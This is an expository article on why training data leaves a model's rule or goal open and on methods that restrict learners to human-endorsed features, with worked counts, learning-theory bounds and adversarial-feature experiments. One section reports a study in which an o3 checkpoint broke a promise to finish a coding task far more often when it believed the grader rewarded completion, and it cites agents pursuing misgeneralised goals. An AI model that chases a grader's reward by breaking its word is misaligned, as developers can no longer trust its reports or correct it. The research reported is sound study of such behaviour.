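# Training methods that restrict learners to human-endorsed features

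## Why training data leaves the goal open, and what a human-endorsed feature is

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and a set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. Some of those rules rely on patterns that people cannot see, or can see but would reject as a reason for a decision. Training methods that restrict learners to human-endorsed features are meant to exclude such rules. Related methods keep several rules until someone can tell which one was intended.

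The usual illustration is a classifier for pictures of cows and camels, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents as a thought experiment. In the training pictures, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels stand in deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

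The camels are invented, but real image classifiers do have trouble with cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. Beery and colleagues then measured the effect using wildlife cameras fixed at twenty sites in the American Southwest. A network trained on pictures from ten of the sites misclassified 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from sites it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removed most of the background, lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, so the error still more than doubled at new sites. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

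A few terms make the problem exact. A hypothesis is a rule from inputs to outputs, or a goal, that a learner could adopt. A feature is any function of the input that a model can use to predict or decide. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it formally as a function from inputs to real numbers, which covers the furriness of an animal, the share of green in a picture and patterns for which nobody has a word. The version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the training data to within a small error. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version of it the ε-optimal set and write it as

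F^ε = { f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε }

Here F is the set of predictors open to the learner, L_p(f) is the expected loss of predictor f on the distribution p that produced the training data, and ε is a small tolerance. The definition depends on the distribution rather than the particular pictures collected, so more pictures of the same kind, such as cows on grass, do not shrink the set or remove the background rule from it.

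Ordinary testing does not expose the problem either. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where every star sat at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated the classes by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters moved the objects. Developers normally make a test set by splitting one collection at random, which would have left the stars and moons in their usual corners. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, whose design treats all positions alike, could not have learned the location rule. The examples therefore determine which shortcuts are available, and the learner's design helps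 determine which member of the version space it ends up with.

### From labels to goals

Systems that act have the same problem with goals. Goal ambiguity means that the version space contains goals that agree in training but recommend different behaviour elsewhere. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe a simulated agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, accompanied by an expert that already did so. The reward was correct, but following the expert earned as much of it as knowing the order did. When the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it as negative reward accumulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats a better-known case, in which an agent headed for a coin's usual place after the coin had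 moved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

In language models the rival goals can be much harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs with an automated grader. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend behaves just like one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies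 a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

The model was a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. One picture of a cow on a beach is enough to distinguish a rule based on the animal from one based on the background. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a wider range of training tasks may not reveal whether a model is pursuing the intended goal or a high score from the grader, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores well on all of them.

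### Perceiving, understanding and endorsing

A human-endorsed feature is one that people can recognise and also accept as a proper ground for the decision. Terms like "interpretable" are ambiguous because they can mean that people perceive a feature, understand it, or endorse its use. People can see the grass behind a cow and understand why grass and cows appear together, but they would not accept the grass as a reason for calling the animal a cow. Some of the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in standard image collections cannot be human-endorsed because people cannot see them.

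Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (*The Need for Interpretable Features*, 2022) encountered the difference while working with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse. A linear regression model gave each case a risk score using more than 400 features. The features were all made by hand and presented in readable language, so they were interpretable by the usual standard. The screeners still distrusted the model. They found one feature, "role of child is sibling is FALSE", confusing. Others, which recorded that the family received food aid, were clear, but the screeners thought they were irrelevant to the risk.

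People also disagree about which features to endorse. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that informs bail decisions in the United States. These included current charges, school grades and the arrest records of friends. All ten are easy to understand, but the majority judged five of them unfair to use. In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74% of their justifications. They cited whether the feature causes the outcome in more than 40%, and whether it can be assessed reliably also in more than 40%.

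Given a person's ratings of a feature on eight such properties, a single simple classifier predicted that person's verdict with over 85% accuracy. So people weighed the properties in much the same way but disagreed about the facts, especially about what causes what. A list of approved features is therefore partly a list of empirical guesses, some of which will be wrong.

Endorsement also covers how a model uses a feature. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts the case of a model that predicted hospital readmission for pneumonia patients and treated asthma as a sign of low risk, because the asthmatic patients in its data had received better care. Asthma is a reasonable feature for such a model to use, but it should raise the predicted risk.

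The terms "core feature" and "spurious feature" also depend on what people intend. A core feature is part of what the label or goal is meant to track. A spurious feature is not, but it still predicts the label in training. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, but machine-learning researchers rarely use it that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that relied on causality to call a correlation spurious. In 126, the complaint was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it (papers could fall into more than one group).

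These complaints can conflict. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that draws nurses as women relies on a stable fact but also reinforces a stereotype. There is little reason to limit a diagnostic system to the features doctors use if it is meant to outperform them, a point Geirhos and colleagues also make about medicine. So a feature can be core without being human-endorsed, because it may be part of what the label tracks even if nobody can recognise it.

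### A version space small enough to count

The effect of forbidding a feature is easiest to see in an example small enough to count every rule. Suppose each picture consists of three binary features: shape (1 for a cow's, 0 for a camel's), background (1 for grass, 0 for sand) and a texture too faint for people to see (1 for present, 0 for absent). The three always agree in training, so the learner sees only 000, labeled 0 for camel, and 111, labeled 1 for cow.

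Three binary features make eight possible inputs, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Training fixes two of the eight outputs and leaves the other six open, so the version space contains 2⁶ = 64 rules. For any input outside the training set, 32 of these rules output "cow" and 32 output "camel".

If we now forbid texture, a rule must give the same answer whether or not the texture is present. Inputs 001 and 110 each differ from a training picture only in texture, so they must get the same answer as that picture. The other four inputs form two pairs, cow-shaped animals on sand and camel-shaped animals on grass. Training leaves open whether each pair is called cow or camel, so four rules remain.

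| Rule | Camel on sand (training) | Cow on grass (training) | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape AND background | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape OR background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding background as well leaves one rule, shape. But someone has to know in advance that background is the wrong thing to use.

The alternative is to ask for labels. With texture already excluded, one picture of a cow on sand labeled "cow" eliminates the background rule and the AND rule, leaving two of the four rules. A picture of a camel on grass labeled "camel" then eliminates OR, leaving only shape. Using further information to choose among hypotheses that all fit the training data is called disambiguation. Lee and colleagues say that a single cow in the desert would be enough to disambiguate their own cow-and-camel example, which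 is right for the two classifiers they consider, one for animals and one for backgrounds. Two labels are needed when AND and OR are also possible. Without the ban on texture, six would be needed, one for every open input.

The ban reduces the number of labels needed by four, but it assumes that texture does not matter. If the labels actually track texture, the ban has removed the intended rule along with 59 others, and the four remaining rules still fit the training data perfectly. The extra labels may not reveal the mistake either. Suppose they are for a cow-shaped animal on sand without the texture, labeled "camel", and a camel-shaped animal on grass with the texture, labeled "cow". Of the four rules, only the background rule fits both labels, so the developer ends up with it without having seen an error. The mistake would become apparent only if two pictures matched in shape and background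 but differed in texture and label. People who cannot see the texture have no particular reason to collect such a pair.

Real inputs do not come as three labelled switches, so the practical methods work indirectly. Adversarial training changes each training input, within a fixed limit, to make the model's answer as wrong as possible, which discourages reliance on features that a small change can flip. Penalties on input gradients, the derivatives of a model's output with respect to each part of its input, push the model to ignore parts that someone has marked as irrelevant. Human annotators can mark regions of a picture, words in a text or whole concepts. Ensembles of deliberately different hypotheses, such as the DivDis method of Lee and colleagues, keep several models that fit the training data and leave the choice between them for later, without forbidding any particular feature.

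### Measuring the shrinkage and the cost

Nobody can list the version space of a large network, so researchers train a handful of models and measure how often they disagree on target data. These are inputs, usually unlabelled, from the conditions in which the model will be used. Lee and colleagues treat two hypotheses as the same if they agree on every target input. This makes the problem manageable, but the answer then depends on which inputs were collected. If the only new input in the three-feature example were 110, the 64 rules would form only two groups.

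Models can also agree when more than one rule fits the data. Ross and colleagues made a set of tiny images whose two classes differed both in the corner pixels and in the top row. Either difference was enough to classify the images, but training from new random starting weights produced the corner rule every time. Someone comparing those models would have found near-perfect agreement and could have wrongly concluded that only one rule fit.

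The other common measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. For cows and camels, the subgroups are the four combinations of animal and background. If 95% of test pictures show the usual combinations, the background rule scores 95% on average and zero on its worst group. Lee and colleagues tested models on a bird-classification benchmark altered so that every waterbird in training had water behind it and every landbird had land. A pair of ordinarily trained models got 34.8% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing. To use this measure, someone must first suspect the background and sort the test pictures by it, so it can't reveal reliance on a feature that nobody has thought of.

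Claims about how a restriction affects accuracy need the same care, because they can refer to two different quantities. One is the accuracy lost under training conditions, where a spurious feature predicts the label and a model without it has less information. The other is the accuracy gained when conditions change and the feature stops predicting the label. Ross and colleagues built a test, Decoy MNIST, that shows both. They added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. On the digits without squares, the same network had reached 98% in training and 96% in testing. Going by those figures, a model that ignored the squares would lose under two points of accuracy while the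 squares were informative, and gain about forty once they were not.

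## What learning theory says about restricting features

In the three-feature example, a ban on texture cut 64 rules to four. For classes too large to count, learning theory measures size by how many labels a learner needs to choose a good rule. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure in a theorem that shows when a restriction on features reduces the number of labels needed. A restriction can have this effect without removing the unintended rules, or remove those rules without reducing the number of labels needed.

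### Explanations as constraints

Pukdee and colleagues define an explanation as a function g(h, x) that takes a model h and an input x and returns a list of numbers. Their main example is the input gradient. For each input, a person specifies a constraint set C(x) of explanations they would accept. For a picture of a cow, C(x) might contain every gradient that is zero on the background pixels.

A surrogate loss φ(h, x) then measures how badly the model violates the constraint at x. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever g(h, x) lies in C(x). The simplest version equals 1 for any violation. Averaging φ over the training distribution D gives φ(h, D), and the restricted class consists of the models whose average violation is at most a tolerance τ:

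H_τ = { h ∈ H : φ(h, D) ≤ τ }

H is the full set of models open to the learner. No labels enter this definition. The labels define the version space, the constraint defines H_τ, and the learner looks for a model in the overlap. (Gradient penalties, such as the one Ross and colleagues use, pursue the same aim by adding the violation to the training loss.)

People can annotate only a limited number of inputs, k, so the learner has to estimate the average violation from those. This works only if the constraints follow some pattern across inputs. If C(x) at one input is unrelated to C(x) at any other, even a thousand annotated pictures won't help the learner predict the constraint for a new one.

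### The bound, term by term

Suppose the learner has n labelled examples and k annotated inputs, all from D. Among the models whose average violation on the annotated inputs is at most τ, it picks the one with the fewest training errors. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this model h satisfies

err(h) ≤ err(h*_{τ−s}) + 2·R_n(H_{τ+s}) + 2·√( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

The left side is the model's error on new examples from D. The first term on the right is the error of the best model in a slightly stricter class, H_{τ−s}. The second is the Rademacher complexity of a slightly looser class, H_{τ+s}. To compute it, one assigns +1 or −1 to n inputs by coin flips, finds the model in the class that best matches them, and averages how well it matches over many repetitions. A class that can match coin flips can also match real labels by accident, so a low training error is weaker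 evidence of low error on new examples. The last term allows for an unlucky sample, and no constraint affects it.

The slack s comes from estimating the violation on only k inputs, and it shrinks as k grows. Since φ is never negative, the stricter class is empty whenever s exceeds τ, and the bound then guarantees nothing. A developer who demands zero violations therefore gets no guarantee from this theorem with any finite number of annotations. Pukdee and colleagues give a second theorem for that case, but it assumes that some error-free model satisfies the constraint exactly.

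For comparison, the standard bound without a constraint is

err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2·R_n(H) + 2·√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where h* is the best model in the whole of H. The constraint lowers the second term because the class is smaller. It can raise the first, because the best model overall may violate the constraint. This is the usual trade between variance and bias: the learner is less likely to be misled by its sample, but the best it can hope for may be worse. With unlimited labels the complexity terms vanish, and on the training distribution the constraint can then only hurt or make no difference.

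### The linear case in numbers

In the clearest worked case, inputs are spread evenly over a unit sphere in d dimensions, and the models are linear with weight vectors of length at most B. The constraint keeps the weights within an angle τ of a reference vector. A linear model's gradient is its weight vector, which is the same at every input, so one exact annotation is enough and the slack disappears.

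Without the constraint, the complexity is at most B/√n. The constraint multiplies this by

sin(τ)·p + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf( √d·sin(τ) / √2 )

and erf is the standard error function. For 100 dimensions and an angle of 0.1 radians, just under six degrees, sin(τ) is 0.0998 and p is 0.682. The factor is therefore 0.068 + 0.159, or about 0.23. Complexity falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the constrained class reaches any given value of this term with 0.227² ≈ 0.052 times as many, roughly a nineteenth.

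The reduction in the whole bound is smaller because the last term does not shrink. With B = 1 and 95% confidence, the two sampling terms total 4.72/√n without the constraint and 3.41/√n with it, so the same guarantee requires about half as many labels. With B = 10, where the complexity term dominates, it requires about a ninth as many.

If the constraint adds bias, so that the best constrained model's error rate is two percentage points higher than the best unconstrained model's, then with B = 1 the constrained bound is the lower of the two only up to about 4,200 labels.

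The factor of 0.23 is also loose. As τ goes to zero, the formula rises to one half, even though the class shrinks to a single direction. The exact expression in the appendix to *Learning with Explanation Constraints* gives about 0.11 for the same dimensions and angle. It also shows that the benefit depends on the data. The constraint only halves the complexity if the inputs cluster along the reference direction, because the data already provide most of the information it adds, but the reduction can be much larger if the inputs are nearly perpendicular to that direction.

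A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of m units and a total output weight of at most B. Keeping the network's gradient within τ of a reference network's gradient improves on the standard bound when τ is below 2B/(3m), two thirds of the average weight per unit. Pukdee and colleagues also found in experiments that the constraints helped mainly when labels were scarce, as the theory predicts.

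### Why saved labels are not resolved ambiguity

All of these bounds concern error on D, where telling cows from camels by background almost always gives the right answer, so a learner that uses this rule meets the guarantee.

The condition for a constraint to remove such a rule follows from the definitions. Let a be the intended rule and b a rival that gives the same outputs on D. The constraint keeps a and removes b only if

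φ(a, D) ≤ τ < φ(b, D)

So the two rules must differ in φ. Since φ depends on a model only through its explanations, g(a, x) and g(b, x) must differ on some share of the training inputs. That is, the rules must differ in the property that the constraint restricts. If they differ but both violate the constraint, the constraint removes the intended rule too.

This excludes constraints that depend only on the model's outputs on D. Pukdee and colleagues also analyse the case where the explanation is the model's output, which must match that of a second, noisy classifier. Such a constraint can reduce the number of labels needed, but a and b have the same outputs on D, so they match the noisy classifier equally well. A constraint on gradients can distinguish them because a gradient depends on what the model would output if the input changed slightly, possibly to one that never occurs in training.

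The two benefits can differ greatly, as in an example with 100 features, each +1 or −1. Feature 1 is the core feature and equals the label. Feature 2 is spurious but always agrees with feature 1 in training, and the other 98 are coin flips. For linear models, the standard complexity bound is B·C/√n, where C² is the average squared length of an input, which is 100 here.

Banning the 98 coin flips lowers C² to 2, so the complexity term requires one fiftieth as many labels. But the learner can still choose either the rule based on feature 1 or the rule based on feature 2, and these disagree on every input where the two features differ. Banning only feature 2 lowers C² to 99, which saves 1% of the labels but removes the spurious rule. A developer who chose the ban that saved more labels would therefore choose the wrong one.

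Another difficulty with real models is that the measured explanation can improve while the model keeps using the shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that constraints on attributions raised agreement with human marks by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

### Bounds for changed conditions

Theorems that cover a change of distribution need extra terms. The bounds that *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) compares include measures of how much the distribution of inputs and the relation between inputs and labels have changed. Most theory on explanations and concepts has no such terms. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves a bound for models that predict through human-named concepts, but only for examples from a single distribution.

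Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, come closer. Their main generalisation theorem is also about the training distribution, but a separate lemma compares two pictures with the same object and different backgrounds. If Δ is the change in the background, the model's output changes by at most

‖background gradient‖·‖Δ‖ + (κ/2)·‖Δ‖²

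The gradient is taken at the training picture, and κ limits how fast gradients can change from one input to the next. If the background gradient is zero, the first part vanishes, which is a reason to expect gradient constraints to help under new conditions.

The second part remains, and it is very large for realistic changes. Suppose the background fills half of a 224 by 224 colour picture, and changing it from pasture to beach shifts each of its colour values by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then ‖Δ‖ is about 55. A vector of class probabilities can't change by more than about 1.4, so the bound is informative only if κ is below roughly 0.001. A model can therefore be flat around every training picture and still change its output substantially when the background changes from pasture to beach.

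The lemma also assumes that someone has divided each input into object and background, and that the label depends only on the object. This assumption settles which features are relevant. The training method Chen and colleagues propose has no such division. It instead identifies important regions using a greyscale copy of the picture, in which a pale beach scores higher than a dark cow. They conclude that their models provably change less under new conditions than ordinary adversarially trained ones, but this holds only if training has reduced the background gradient, which the lemma does not establish.

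### Counting what concept constraints leave

The most precise recent results come from neuro-symbolic learning, where a neural network recognises concepts in an input and a logical rule derives the label from them. In this setting, researchers can sometimes count the remaining hypotheses exactly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The rule treats the two concepts alike, so a network can confuse them and still stop whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous under a new rule that lets the car pass in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road.

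Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask when a set of constraints leaves only the intended meaning. In their smallest example, a network must assign the names 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of digit image. It knows only that the first and fourth kinds add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight assignments fit. Telling the network which images show a 1 leaves two, and identifying the 0s as well leaves one. (Takemura and colleagues print four rather than two after the first step, which is the count if different digits may share a name.)

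For the answer to be unique, swapping two names must never turn one valid assignment into another. This is not enough, because rotating three or more names can also leave every constraint satisfied. Checking uniqueness is coNP-complete in general, so no method is likely to be fast on every large problem. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed to identify the right assignment grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but in the worst case someone has to label every concept in dispute. Labels help only where the candidates disagree, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the search for the test that takes the least effort among those on which two causal models disagree.

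Trained networks do learn wrong labels that fit their training data. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 pictures of cats and birds in six groups of four. The learner was given only the number of cats in each group, and 9,216 ways of labelling the pictures fit those counts. All 96 training runs satisfied every count, but 93 mislabelled at least one picture. Models that fitted the same counts differed by a median of 11.2 percentage points in accuracy on new pictures.

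The number of unintended solutions grows sharply if the model must also learn the logical rule. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 unintended solutions when the rule is given and about 100,000 when it is learned. They also prove the kind of guarantee that the label-saving bounds lack. If there are no unintended solutions and certain other conditions hold, every model that fits the training data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule, up to renaming, and is right on combinations of concepts that never appeared in training. These conditions include that each picture fully determines its concepts and that the concepts fully determine the label. The guarantee does not extend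 to digits written in a new style.

Bortolotti and colleagues ran an experiment in which the count is not zero. The training pairs were two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model could get all of these right by reducing each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second from the first, but this fails when an even digit comes before an odd one. The researchers gave the model different kinds of help, then tested it on those pairs. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

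| Help beyond the odd/even labels | Familiar pairs | Even digit first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Training the rule on the true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for the digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On familiar pairs, the model with no help did slightly better than the one with full help. When Bortolotti and colleagues fed the true digits directly to the rule learned with full help, it scored only 0.69 on the new pairs, and the score varied widely between runs.

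## Predictive features that people cannot see

The faint texture in the three-feature example was invented, but Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks rely on comparable patterns in standard image datasets. Researchers still disagree about what those patterns are.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. They rescale every feature f to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

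E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data distribution. This means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still does so after an attacker has changed the input:

E[ min_δ y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The minimum runs over a set of allowed changes δ, often all changes whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value) is at most ε. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

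For example, suppose an animal's shape sets one input value to +1 or −1, its texture sets another to +0.1 or −0.1, and both signs always match the label. After rescaling, both features have a usefulness of 1. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can reduce the shape value from 1 to 0.5, which still has the right sign, but can move the texture value from 0.1 to −0.4, which takes the rescaled feature from 1 to −4. Ordinary training does not favor the shape, because its loss depends only on usefulness without an attacker.

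*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even when nothing invisible predicts the label. One way to make such a feature is to add a faint, meaningless pattern to a visible, predictive feature. The combination is useful because of the visible part and non-robust because of the faint part. So the definition alone can't establish that invisible predictive features exist.

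### Removing the invisible features from the data

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a training set without non-robust features. They used a network they had trained adversarially and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a second at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps so that the network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the first. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label. Features that the robust network did not use came from the random picture, so they should no longer predict the label.

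They then trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of the original test pictures correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could change each picture by a length of 0.25. A network trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 4.5%. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network's features. A network trained on that set scored 87.7% without an attacker, even though the set's pictures mostly resembled the random starting pictures and so seemed mislabelled. It scored 0.8% under attack.

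Ordinary training on altered data had produced a more robust network, but the gain is small against stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an attacker that could change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The network trained on robustified pictures was 2.0% accurate under this attack, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) had found a similar gap in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and concluded that robust features alone are not enough to make a model robust.

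A better explanation, from Crawford and colleagues, is that the new network had gone back to non-robust features. When they used it to make another set of pictures, the results looked like the random starting pictures, as in the control. They suggest that a robust feature can consist of many useful non-robust ones, which a new network can learn separately. Filtering the examples therefore does not determine which features the next network will use.

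### Pictures that look mislabelled

The better-known experiment keeps the invisible features and makes the visible ones useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then chose a target class for each training picture. They altered each picture so that the network would assign it to its target class, limiting the change to a length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, a change of length 0.5 shifts each value by about two brightness levels. They relabelled each picture with its target class, so the label looks wrong to a person. Finally, they trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

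Random relabelling picks each picture's target class at random. Fixed relabelling always uses the next class in the list, so every deer gets the label "dog". Both methods were also tested on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad animal classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
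| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Fixed relabelling gives lower scores than random relabelling but stronger evidence, because visible features can also help when the labels are random. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, a cat has the value 1.1 if its new label is "cat" and 0.9 if it is "dog". A dog has −0.9 or −1.1. Pictures labelled "cat" then average 0.1 and pictures labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network could learn that difference and then classify ordinary cats and dogs perfectly without using any invisible feature. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the averages are −0.9 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", so a network that learned the visible feature would get every ordinary picture wrong.

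To measure how much robust features could contribute, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures using only ten features that he could prove were robust. After random relabelling, it scored 23.5% on the original test set, a sizeable part of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. A more powerful classifier might have scored higher. After fixed relabelling, it scored 6.8%, below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed version.

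Fixed relabelling also rules out a possibility that the definition leaves open, that the useful part of each "non-robust" feature is visible. If it were, the perturbation would flip only the meaningless part, and the network would learn to associate the visible part with the wrong class. But the network gave the true label on 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted label on 16.2%, so it had learned from both kinds of feature and followed the invisible ones more often when the two conflicted.

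### What this adds to the version space

A rule that uses only features people cannot see may not belong to the version space. On CIFAR-10, such a rule's accuracy of 43.7% or 63.3% is too low to fit the data to within a small error. On Restricted ImageNet, the network trained on randomly relabelled pictures would qualify only with an error tolerance of about 12%.

The larger effect comes from rules that mix the two kinds of feature. In the example with shape and texture, infinitely many rules fit the training data perfectly, because any rule that adds the two rescaled features with positive weights does so. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can overturn any of these rules that gives the texture more than a quarter of the shape's weight. The same thing happens in real networks. Given their separate scores, the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks of Ilyas and colleagues must both be right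 on at least the same 86% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. At an attack length of 0.5, the ordinary network gets none right, while the adversarially trained network gets 71% right.

On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the networks trained on relabelled pictures still scored 55% with random relabelling and 44% with fixed relabelling. The invisible features are therefore not specific to one sample, and testing on new pictures of the same kind does not distinguish them from visible features.

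Checking the labels does not help either, as a short argument in Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows. Renaming the classes in the fixed relabelling experiment makes every training label correct again, but the pictures still contain the invisible features of the next class. A person inspecting this training set would see nothing wrong with it. By symmetry, though, a network trained on it will give systematically shifted answers on 43.7% of ordinary test pictures, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

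### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran mainly argued that some adversarial examples exploit faults in one particular network rather than features of the data. He constructed such "bugs" by changing each picture to fool one network but not ten others trained from different random starts. With changes of length up to 2.5, the attack fooled its target 99.3% of the time and a freshly trained network 1.7% of the time. A standard attack of the same size fooled the fresh network 82.5% of the time.

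He then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with both kinds of attack. The table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues, who also made perturbations with an adversarially trained network. On the test set, a network gives true labels if it follows the invisible features and shifted labels if it follows the visible ones.

| Source of the perturbations | Largest change | True labels | Shifted labels |
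|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (Ilyas and colleagues) | length 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained network (Ilyas and colleagues) | length 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Standard attack (Nakkiran) | length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Standard attack (Nakkiran) | 8 levels per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Bugs only (Nakkiran) | length 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Bugs only (Nakkiran) | 8 levels per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

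The new network learned nothing about the true classes from the bugs. In the fourth row, which used a different kind of attack, the new network followed the visible features more often, so the preference for invisible features depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

A network can be fragile even when the data have no fragile features. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can still tell the pictures apart after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after the network had trained long enough to memorise nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

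Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* that bugs exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features are a cause of adversarial examples, which means that fixing every bug would not eliminate adversarial examples.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training pictures it misclassified. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. In another experiment, a network trained only on pictures of clothing, labelled by a digit classifier, recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Wallace's explanation is that the labels transmit what the first network has learned.

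Engstrom and colleagues replied that transmitting features is what they had in mind. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, the next network, trained on its mistakes, will learn the same association, which will often give the right answer. They also noted that networks learn nothing useful from Nakkiran's bugs, even though the bugs' labels match the first network's answers. Their reply is convincing, but Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself indicate invisible features, since a green background is easy to see. The evidence for invisibility comes from the small size of the perturbations and the failure of visible features under fixed relabelling.

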